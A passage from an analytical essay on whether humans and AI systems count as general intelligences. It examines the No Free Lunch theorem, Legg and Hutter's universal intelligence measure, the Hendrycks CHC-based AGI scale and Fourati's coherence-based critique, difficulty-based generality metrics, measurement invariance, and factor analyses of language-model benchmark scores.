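LeCun's explanation for why people feel general fits his examples poorly. In February 2026 he said that we can imagine only problems we can understand, and then mentioned route planning, chess and solving equations, as Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports. People understand all three well enough to have written programs that outperform humans at them, so we can clearly imagine these problems, although there may be others we cannot.

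### What does the No Free Lunch theorem prove?

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a mathematical result from the 1990s, the No Free Lunch theorem, which has one version for learning and another for search. David Wolpert proved the first and, with William Macready, the second. A small example shows how the version for learning works. A forager knows which of the local mushrooms are edible and must now guess about three new kinds. There are eight possibilities, from all three being edible to all three being poisonous. If she guesses that all are edible, she will be right about:

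- three kinds in one of the eight possibilities
- two kinds in three of them
- one kind in three of them
- none in the last.

Her average is 1.5 out of 3, the same as from tossing a coin. Any other guess has the same average, whatever she has learned about other mushrooms, because the eight possibilities include every combination. In general, every learning method does equally well on new cases when averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally. For each problem on which a method does well, there is an "inverse" problem on which it does badly (*Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008).

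Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that require a machine to be good at literally anything. The theorem is much less useful for deciding whether people are general. It gives a person, Deep Blue and a coin the same average performance, so if that tie proved that people are narrow, it would also prove that they are no broader than a coin.

The tie also depends on which problems go into the average. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition for search problems. For each problem in the set, the set must also contain every problem made by shuffling which result goes with which input, and all the problems must be equally likely. Igel and Toussaint conclude that problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

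In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain that an average over all possible data sets is mostly an average over noise, because almost all of those data sets have no pattern to learn. A random string of ones and zeros has less than one chance in 10²⁹ of having a description at least 100 bits shorter than itself. Real-world data contains patterns, so it usually has a much shorter description. The researchers also found that neural networks designed for images could learn from tables of unrelated data, such as airline delays. This suggests that different real problems share enough structure for one kind of learner to handle many of them.

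Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems do not recommend treating all problems as equally likely. But he warns that showing that some problems are more likely than others is not enough to establish which method is better. One must also show that the method suits the problems that actually occur. People's success in thousands of occupations is evidence that their methods suit at least the problems those occupations involve.

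The theorem does show that every successful learner is specialised in a weak sense, because its success depends on the world having the kinds of pattern it looks for. The forager may assume that similar mushrooms are similarly poisonous, and she would do badly in a world where they were not. Scientists also depend on such assumptions, but this hardly makes them narrow.

### General or universal?

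Hassabis replied publicly to LeCun in December 2025, accusing him of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence is the ability to do well over all computable tasks, a far wider range than any human covers. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a way to score it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, and V is the agent's expected performance in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, and the sum runs over all such environments. An environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Because simple environments count more, the tie in the No Free Lunch theorem does not arise. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest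 program.

Even this measure lets strengths offset weaknesses, and it gives a score rather than a pass or fail. People would have some universal intelligence, though perhaps very little compared with what is possible.

Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he argues that brains could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He describes brains as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

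We can infer little about actual people from what they could learn in principle. Someone with enough paper could follow the instructions of any computer program by hand. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, and a person who worked through one position a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play. They might also finish without understanding chess, since people can follow instructions without learning. A cheap programmable calculator with unlimited memory could carry out the same computations, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

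Hassabis draws better evidence from what people have done. The Decoder reports that he finds it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. Many people contributed to these inventions, but each engineer on the 747 had to learn something that no hunter-gatherer needed.

The reply that people can handle only a tiny sliver of all possible problems is less convincing, because it repeats the counting argument. The same is true of every finite mind, so what matters is which problems the sliver contains. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls human intelligence general because it lets us cook, read, argue, do mathematics and enjoy a film, though it allows that very few people are equally good at everything. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that human competence reflects a narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks, and therefore meets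 no formal notion of generality. Both can be true, because competence can be limited to one range of tasks and still be general within that range, as a general hospital's is within medicine.

People can therefore be general in the ordinary sense without being universal. But their success at human tasks does not show that they, or machines modelled on them, could do every possible task.

Chollet thinks the choice of which tasks should count is subjective. We could rely less on human preferences by asking how far a species can go beyond the tasks that shaped its evolution. People seem to do exceptionally well by this standard, since no other animal is known to have learned anything as far from its evolutionary tasks as algebra is from ours. The comparison may still be biased in our favour, because we recognise cleverness more easily when it resembles our own. Chollet's example is the octopus,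 whose camouflage is complex and highly adaptable but seldom strikes people as intelligent.

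## Can generality be measured separately from the total score?

Anyone who wants to put a number on generality has to choose some tasks, and the tests that psychologists give to people offer a ready-made set. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten domains from CHC theory for machines and made each worth 10%. A total of 100% means that a machine matches a well-educated adult. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

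| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
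| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | finding stored knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The ten domains break down into 47 smaller scores. General knowledge has five parts worth 2 points each, and speed has ten worth 1 point each. To test memory storage, an evaluator might ask the machine to recall a grocery list from the day before. With no fixed set of questions, evaluators use the best tests they can find and judge the answers themselves, so two evaluators can arrive at different totals.

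The paper contains two totals for GPT-5. Its summary table lists 5 points for working memory and 58% overall. But the detailed working memory scores (2 points for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining senses) add up to 4, which lowers the total to 57%.

GPT-5 seems to be the latest model with a published score on this scale. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also relies on the 2025 figures. Between November 2025 and June 2026, six models set new records on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation. GPT-5's profile is therefore a poor guide to what the best machines can do now, though it is still a useful example of how to score a machine.

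### How much offsetting does the scale allow?

The definition of AGI requires full marks in every domain, because a machine can't reach 100% without them. Strengths can offset weaknesses only in scores below 100%, and only to a limited extent, because no domain is worth more than 10 points. A machine that does mathematics better than any human gets the same 10 points as one that does it about as well as an educated adult.

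Most people would presumably also score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say a full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than having a college degree. The scale is modelled on people, but they report no human scores, so it is unclear how far below 100% a generally intelligent person can score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that averaging could make a machine appear general even if it fails completely at something as important as memory or reasoning. This isn't a problem for the definition itself, since such a machine cannot reach 100%. But the objection is reasonable for scores below 100%, which people are likely to read as progress towards AGI. GPT-5, for example, appears to be more than halfway there, although it stores nothing new.

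Fourati's alternative is the generalised mean. For scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. It is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s over all the scores. As p falls toward −∞, the result approaches the lowest score, and in that limit strengths don't count.

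The hypothetical student with marks of 98, 94, 70, 52 and 36 has an arithmetic mean of 70, a geometric mean of 66 and a harmonic mean of 61. Her classmate with 70 in everything gets 70 on all three. The geometric and harmonic means penalize low scores more, so they separate two people with the same total, though not by much when neither has a score near zero.

Fourati does not choose a single p. He calculates the mean for every value from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and takes the curve's average height as his summary:

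Area score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-5 falls from 58% on the ordinary average to 24% on this measure, and GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%. Fourati's 58% for GPT-5 comes from the summary table, which gives the model 5 points for working memory, but the component scores in his appendix add up to 4.

### The trouble with zero

GPT-5's zero for memory storage creates a technical problem. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny number, or floor, of one millionth. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's geometric mean is then

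(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0.16

or 16%. With a floor of 1% instead, it is 39%. GPT-5's memory is equally bad in both calculations. Even the choice of scale matters, because the same floor of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 100 would give 10%. The area score inherits the problem, and rises from 24% to about 36% with the higher floor.

The scores are too imprecise to show which floor is right. Evaluators award them by judgement, mostly in whole points, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe memory storage as "near 0%". Fourati calls his floor a minimal detectable competence, but a test like this could not detect a millionth of a person's ability to form memories.

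A very small floor also distorts the value of improvement. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise 3 points to 61%, while its geometric mean would rise about 40 points, from 16% to 55%. He takes such jumps as a sign that modest progress in the weakest areas can greatly improve overall coherence. But about 24 of those 40 points come from raising memory storage from zero to 1%, a change a user might never notice.

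Fourati offers some outside evidence for his measure. It gives GPT-5 24%, which is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, where one version scored about 18% and another about 10%. It gives GPT-4 7%, close to that model's 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. These matches are weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a machine solves is a different quantity from the percentage of an adult's abilities it has. For example, the average person solves about 60% of ARC-AGI-2, but this doesn't mean that the average person is 60% of a general intelligence.

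### How would a deaf person score?

Imagine a deaf woman who gets zero for auditory processing and full marks in the nine other domains. The different rules give her and GPT-5 these scores:

| Rule | GPT-5, floor of one millionth | GPT-5, floor of 1% | Deaf woman, floor of one millionth | Deaf woman, floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 58% | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 16% | 39% | 25% | 63% |
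| Harmonic mean | 0.001% | 9% | 0.001% | 9% |
| Area score | 24% | 36% | 38% | 56% |

The harmonic mean gives her and GPT-5 almost the same score, although she has full marks in nine domains and GPT-5 has them in two. With Fourati's floor, her area score is also below 40%, which is what a machine that scored 40% in every domain would get. That machine would have less than half her ability in everything except hearing.

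Her real score would be slightly lower, since 2 of the working memory points are for remembering sounds. A blind person would lose 10 points for visual processing and 4 for visual working memory, so even the ordinary average could not exceed 86%.

Nearly everyone would agree that this woman is generally intelligent. A strict rule fails here because it treats every domain as essential, as landing is for a pilot. Hearing is useful, but people can learn, reason, work and converse in sign language without it. Someone who could store no new memories would be much worse off, because most learning depends on memory. The formulas cannot reflect this difference, since all of the woman's scores in the table would stay the same if she could hear perfectly but stored no memories.

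Moving p closer to 1 would make the rule more lenient, but that leniency would extend to memory too. It would be better to require a minimum only in the domains that general intelligence needs. Each of those domains would need its own argument, based on facts about how abilities depend on one another.

Fourati cites research suggesting that limits in working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning and learning, and argues that extreme imbalance among a person's abilities usually goes with impairment. This is a good reason to treat working memory as more important than, say, musical judgement, but it doesn't justify applying the same penalty to both.

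Fourati is less convincing when he says that a person's overall intelligence score reflects consistent adequacy across reasoning, memory, perception and other core faculties. An IQ total has no minimum for any part, and being very weak in one area carries no extra penalty. Because abilities correlate, his description may fit many people, but the scoring does not require consistent adequacy.

Scores under the strict rules also depend on how finely each domain is divided. Fourati recalculates each domain from its parts and finds that GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning drops to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. He concludes that the published domain scores are inflated. GPT-4's general knowledge score is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. It drops from 80% to 6% because the model got zero for culture, which covers current affairs and recognising famous people, despite full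 marks for common sense, science, social science and history. By the same rule, someone with congenital amusia who had full marks in the other four parts of auditory processing would also get 6% for that domain, if the parts counted equally.

Fourati's method can still be useful for detecting uneven profiles. He also applied it to 17 ordinary AI benchmarks and found that models with similar averages could score very differently once p fell below zero. He accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence. The curve is more informative than its average height because a steep drop suggests that the profile contains a very low score. But readers could also find that score by looking at the profile, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing alongside the total.

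### Success on everything up to a given difficulty

In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality based on the difficulty of tasks rather than on scores in separate domains. By their definition, an agent is fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty, even if it fails at everything harder. That level depends on the agent's capability, which they measure separately. An assistant that could do a wide range of easy tasks but no difficult ones would therefore be general without being very capable.

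They plot an agent's success rate, ψ(h), against difficulty, h. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The next quantity, spread, measures how far the curve departs from a perfect step, in which the success rate is 100% up to some difficulty and zero beyond it:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, so it is infinite for a perfect step. To compare tests with different scales, the researchers also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. If q is the highest difficulty on the test, it is

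γ = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

Suppose an exam has equal numbers of questions at four levels of difficulty, each one unit wide, so that q is 4. These four candidates all answer half the questions correctly:

| Correct answers at each level, from easiest to hardest | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 100%, 75%, 25%, 0% | 2 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
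| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 2 | 2.8 | −1 |

The third candidate might be a specialist. If half the questions at each level are in mathematics and half are in French, she could have answered all the mathematics questions and none of the French ones. The first candidate knows the easier half of both subjects. Both have the same average score, but the new measure distinguishes them without anyone having to label the questions by subject.

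This is an advantage over Fourati's method, which depends on how one divides the domains. Unlike g, the measure also describes a single individual.

### What did the researchers find?

The researchers gave 496 people 23 mazes and asked them to find a route through each that collected as many dots as possible. The average normalised generality was 0.31, so people usually did better on the easier mazes, but the pattern was far from perfect. About 13% had a generality score below zero because they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. No single statistical factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variation between people. Some individuals were nevertheless very general, which supports the claim that individual generality is different from g.

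On a second test, 48 people and 12 simple computer programs continued letter series or filled gaps in them. The people averaged 0.45. Two of the programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet, which let them solve some hard series. They performed very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they failed easy series that followed other patterns.

The comparison with animals used earlier experiments in which people, five macaques and six artificial neural networks identified objects in distorted pictures. People ranked first in both generality and capability, and the best network, a version of GoogLeNet, ranked second in both. On the easiest pictures, humans and monkeys always had success rates above 60%, but none of the networks did. In another experiment, ten rats had to tell new smells from up to 72 they had met before. Most rats had a generality near zero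 because remembering more smells did not make the task consistently harder for them.

However, the machines were more general than the humans on one set of tasks in which the test-taker learned from rewards.

The researchers also checked whether more capable agents were less general, as a version of Spearman's law of diminishing returns would predict. The correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for people on the letter series, so neither showed this pattern. It appeared clearly only when 419 computer programs classified iris flowers, and only with one of the two measures of difficulty.

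These results do not yet show whether people are general across subjects, which is what matters for the argument from test scores. Someone who solves all the easy mazes is general across mazes but may know no French. To test generality across subjects, researchers would need to put mazes, French and mathematics on the same scale of difficulty.

The researchers could rank tasks by how many people fail them, but the scale would then favour minds that find the same things difficult as people do. A machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers perfectly but could not tie a shoelace would look like a specialist, even if the two tasks were equally demanding in themselves. Where they can, the researchers prefer to measure difficulty by features of the task itself, such as how much the agent must remember. The choice of measure still affects the results, since the most capable of the iris programs was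 a neural network under one measure of difficulty and a much simpler statistical method under the other.

The measure also works poorly for the deaf woman. Suppose a tenth of the questions at every level require hearing and she answers all the others correctly. Her success rate is then 90% at every level. Normalised generality is zero whenever the success rate is the same at every level, so she gets the same figure as someone who answers at random. If the test continued to questions twice as hard as any she could answer, her normalised generality would be 0.91. The normalised figure can therefore be very misleading near the top of a test. Her spread is the same in both cases, so it is a safer guide.

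But spread depends on the mix of questions. If French made up a tenth of the exam instead of half, the candidate who knew only mathematics would have a spread of 1.2 instead of 2. The researchers don't have to name the subjects, but whoever writes the exam still decides how much each one counts.

### Is any choice of tasks and weights arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no way of scoring general intelligence can avoid this problem. Any such score would require dividing all cognitive tasks into types, weighting each type, measuring performance on it and combining the results. Their objection explicitly covers formulas that give a low total to anyone who is very bad at something important, so it applies to Fourati's measure as well as to the average. They see the precision of a score such as 3.56 as artificial.

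The ten-domain scale of Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out six further domains of the human classification, most of them physical or sensory, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. If all 16 domains had equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on the extra six, its total would drop from 58% to 36%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, credits the scale for taking its domains from an outside theory, but finds that the weights and the rule for combining them are still a matter of choice. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable, and say they chose equal ones to prioritise breadth.

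However, an arbitrary choice may make little difference. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all 47 of the smaller scores, so it comes out equal or ahead however one groups and weights them, and whether one uses an average or a stricter mean. That could change only if someone found a new task at which GPT-4 is better and added it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept comparisons of this kind themselves, saying that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

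Other conclusions hold for a wide range of weights. If each domain could count for anything between 5% and 15%, GPT-5's average would lie between 45% and 71%. This range is too wide for the difference between 57% and 58% to matter, but it rules out both a machine with almost no breadth and one that matches an educated adult on everything. If the other domains share the remaining weight equally, the deaf woman has a higher average than GPT-5 unless hearing counts for more than about 41% of the total, which few people would defend.

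The objection is much stronger when each of two profiles is higher than the other in some domains. Imagine someone who scores 50% in every domain. GPT-5 scores higher than this person on the ordinary average (58% to 50%) but lower on Fourati's area score (24% to 50%). Neither rule is obviously right for intelligence in general, but choosing between GPT-5 and the person can be easier for a particular purpose. An employer who needs someone to keep track of a project for several weeks should choose the person, because the work depends on remembering what happened earlier. GPT-5 is the better choice for solving a mathematics problem this afternoon.

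## Does a test score mean the same thing when a machine earns it?

Employers can rarely watch an applicant for several weeks before choosing, so they rely on something shorter, such as an exam. The Uniform Bar Examination takes two days and tests very little of a person's ability to interview clients or manage cases that last for years, yet states let people who pass it do both. Passing can show that someone is ready for this work only because, in people, the skills the exam tests usually come with skills it leaves out.

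Some untested skills rise and fall with the tested ones. Someone who reads long legal problems accurately in an exam will probably read contracts accurately at work. Other skills hardly vary between people. Nearly every candidate can remember a conversation from that morning, so an examiner would learn little by checking. Human exams therefore skip many of the most basic human abilities, and a machine may lack some of these.

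Suppose half of the people who take a law exam could handle a real case competently. If 90% of the competent ones pass and only 5% of the others do, about 95% of the people who pass are competent. Now suppose developers have trained language models on so much legal text that 90% of the models pass, both among those that could handle a case and among those that couldn't. A pass on the same exam, with the same pass mark, is then no evidence of competence, because the skill it tests is no longer correlated with the untested skill of handling a case. If 10% of all the models are competent, so are 10% of the models that pass.

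GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues warn in *Position* (2025) that such results encourage misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up. One episode cannot show how often this happens. The lawyers had presumably passed the bar exam themselves, so the episode also casts some doubt on how well the exam predicts careful work by humans.

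The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that tests for people also assume nobody has memorised much of the internet. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Small changes to a question can also lower a model's score. Researchers at Apple took an arithmetic problem in which Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. This doesn't change the answer, but additions like it made several models do much worse. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence that a high score can hide weaknesses than that the best current systems have them.

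### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI differs from us in what it can do or how it does it. Strangeness comes in degrees, and an octopus is stranger to us than a dog. Because a strange mind's abilities do not come in the usual human combinations, Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not treat a language model's above-average IQ score as a sign of broad abilities, even if such a score is a sign of them in people.

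Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to failures. A program that classifies images might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, or change its answer after an alteration too small for people to see. Some critics conclude that these programs have learned nothing about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being that did not. They also cite 2019 experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the errors were not random, because classifiers responded consistently to features of the altered images that people cannot see.

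This defence works well against a single odd failure, but it is weaker when failures form a pattern that affects many tasks. Models that make mistakes when a problem includes irrelevant details would have trouble with much ordinary work, because real problems are full of them.

The warning about success may also be too strong as a general rule. A high score on one kind of task is some evidence of ability at another if the two abilities are correlated across AI systems, whether or not they are in people. Researchers can check this by testing many models on both kinds of task.

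### When does a score measure the same ability?

Psychologists had a similar problem long before AI, when they gave a test designed for one group to another. An arithmetic test with long written questions might measure arithmetic in native speakers and mostly reading in people who are still learning the language. For scores to be comparable, the test needs measurement invariance: test-takers with the same ability must have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues write the condition as

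F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the ability, g is the group and F is the probability distribution of scores. If the condition holds, someone who already knows a test-taker's ability cannot predict the score any better by learning the group.

A simple model for part i of a test is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ability is zero on the chosen scale, the loading λᵢ is the number of marks gained for each unit of ability, and εᵢ is everything else, including luck. Suppose zero is the ability of an average law graduate, and people's expected score is 50 + 10ξ. A person who scores 70 then has an estimated ability of 2, well above average. If memorised text raises only the intercept, to 75, for language models, a model that scores 70 has an estimated ability of −0.5, which is below average.

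Researchers would test for invariance by giving the same questions to many people and many models, estimating the intercepts and loadings separately for each group, and checking whether the estimates differ by more than chance. If only the loadings match, the test may measure the same kind of ability in both groups, but a person and a model with equal scores may still have different amounts of it.

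One model's exam result is not enough to show whether a score means the same thing for machines as for people, and it is unclear what a fair sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are versions of a few original models. Researchers also disagree about whether a model resembles one person or a whole population, since it can answer as many different characters.

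Even a perfect match would not rule out memorisation. If memorised text raised the score on every part by exactly as much as greater ability would, the statistics would be the same in both cases. Researchers would need evidence from outside the test to distinguish them, such as how well the models handle real cases.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) made this kind of comparison for personality tests and found that the loadings in models' answers differed substantially from those in people's. Average scores can conceal such a difference. These tests often use a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some questions. If a test reverses half of its questions, a model that answers 4 to everything gets an average of 3, and people's averages in one large sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. The model would look typically human without having any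 consistent personality. Personality is not ability, so this does not settle what exam scores measure, but it shows why similar totals are poor evidence of invariance.

### Do abilities go together in AI models?

Even if people and machines need separate scales, a short test could still support a broad conclusion about a machine if abilities correlate across machines. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, an early analysis of 29 language models, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, together accounted for 82% of the variation. The statistical model fitted poorly, as they expected with so few language models.

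In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample and found an average correlation of 0.73 and a single strong general factor. They had expected four broad abilities from CHC theory beneath it, but the statistical model with those abilities gave impossible results. They instead found a smaller factor that combined knowledge and reading. So the machines had something like g without the rest of the expected human structure, although Ilić and Gignac themselves decided which human ability each test measured.

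The two results conflict less than they seem to. Correlations among the three factors in the earlier analysis ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so there could also be a general factor above them. The *ADELE technical blog* also treats the disagreement as a sign that researchers have not yet found a set of tests that covers the relevant abilities.

More recent analyses mostly find one dominant dimension. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on six tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten well-known tests, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five for its main result.

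| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor or component | What else appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% | two more factors, with 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | a smaller factor for knowledge and reading |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% | the six tests behave like about two |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | no second factor |
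| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | a second component, with 7% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some are for factors and others are for principal components, which tend to explain slightly more of the variation. In another data set, from *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variation, and up to three factors were stronger than random data would produce.

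In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons for the higher figures in machines. Models can answer hundreds or thousands of questions without tiring, which reduces measurement error. On the shorter tests, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.73 to 0.63. The tests also used only text, with no spatial puzzles. The reliance on text can't be the whole explanation, since even the verbal parts of human IQ tests correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60.

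The range of tests does seem to matter. Epoch AI's capabilities index draws on 39 tests, including video, computer use, games, science and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed data behind the index and found that the first component captured only about half the variation, close to the human figure. Many scores were missing, and the analysis filled them in from models with similar results, which may have made the tests look more closely related than they are.

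In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.68 means that a model two standard deviations above average on a coding test has only about a 3% chance of being below average on a mathematics test. According to The Yale Review, one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. That seems wrong about differences between models on well-known tests, though it could still be right about how a single model handles two versions of the same question.

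### What could produce the correlations?

If a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, scores on almost all the tests would correlate, because older children do better at most things. Differences in size and training may produce similar correlations among language models. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values adjusted during a model's training, so parameter count accounts for about 29% of the variation in the general factor. Scale may matter more than this figure suggests, because parameter count leaves out how much text each model was trained on.

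Krakauer removed the improvement expected from each model's release date. The first component then fell from 90% to 77%, so improvement over time is only part of the explanation. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, so scale may explain some of the rest.

Grouping models differently can reverse a correlation. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, mathematics scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with scores on a test of reasoning about long stories. In a group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size. Large models tend to beat small ones on both tests, which produces a positive correlation overall even if, among models of similar size, those that do better on one test tend to do worse on the other. The 188 models were not a random sample, so their correlation may not apply to other models.

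Training can also improve some abilities without improving others. In the 2023 analysis of 29 models, those trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) found that instruction following depended less on model size and the amount of data than other skills did. Developers often add this skill in a later stage of training.

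Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason step by step arrived. He calls the second figure provisional, and it may mean very little. Even if four models had random scores on four tests, the first component would explain at least half of the variation on average, because so few models leave little room for other patterns.

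He also removed the first component from the five-test data and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He takes this as a sign of specialised skills beneath the general factor. However, the five tests count almost equally in the first component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to nearly zero. That alone forces the average correlation to be about −0.25, and he found −0.24. The positive correlations between advanced mathematics and difficult science questions (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53) are more informative.

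Two further explanations are that most language models learn from much of the same text, and that companies train their models for the tests that customers and journalists use to compare them. If every company works hardest on the same twenty tests, the company with the most money and talent may do best on all of them, even if getting better at one test doesn't help with the others.

Epoch AI calls this possibility the "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability improves performance on all tasks. The two worlds would produce much the same test scores. But in the deep world, passing the bar exam would be evidence that a model had many untested abilities, whereas in the contingent world it would be evidence only of abilities that the developer had also paid to improve.

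Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in its second component. Models that scored high on it tended to do well on tasks that involve operating a computer, and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities. The evidence is weak because the component was only borderline significant. Testing models on an unusual task that no company had trained for would help, but outsiders seldom know what the training included.

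Whatever explains these correlations, they describe differences between models. Like g in people, they cannot show how broad any one model's abilities are. They would also not reveal an ability that every model lacked, such as storing new memories, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

### How uneven are the leading models?

A model can lead overall and rank much lower in an important subject. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the model with the best average over the six tests came 441st of 4,576 in mathematics, which was still in the top tenth. When Sha and Zhao gave the tests random weights, a different model came first 38% of the time.

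Comparing models with people reveals larger gaps. Raw percentages on two tests are a poor measure of unevenness because one test may be harder, so it helps to compare each score with those of similar groups of people. By August 2026, the best score by any model on GPQA Diamond was about 95%, compared with 81% for experts in the relevant field. On a test of hazardous chemistry, the best model scored 81% and experts 43%. On abstract visual puzzles, however, experts were still ahead, and the best models had probably only just overtaken the average person. On long tasks such as software projects, the best models were roughly level with skilled people who were not specialists. These best scores may come from different models, just as the results of a pool of experts come from different people, and no single model can exceed them on any test.

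Most people without specialist training do very well on the simplest visual puzzles and hardly better than chance on GPQA Diamond. Many models have done well on GPQA Diamond but poorly on the puzzles. If both tests measured one ability in the same way for people and machines, whoever had more of that ability should do better on both. So at least one of the tests must depend on something else, which is a failure of measurement invariance.

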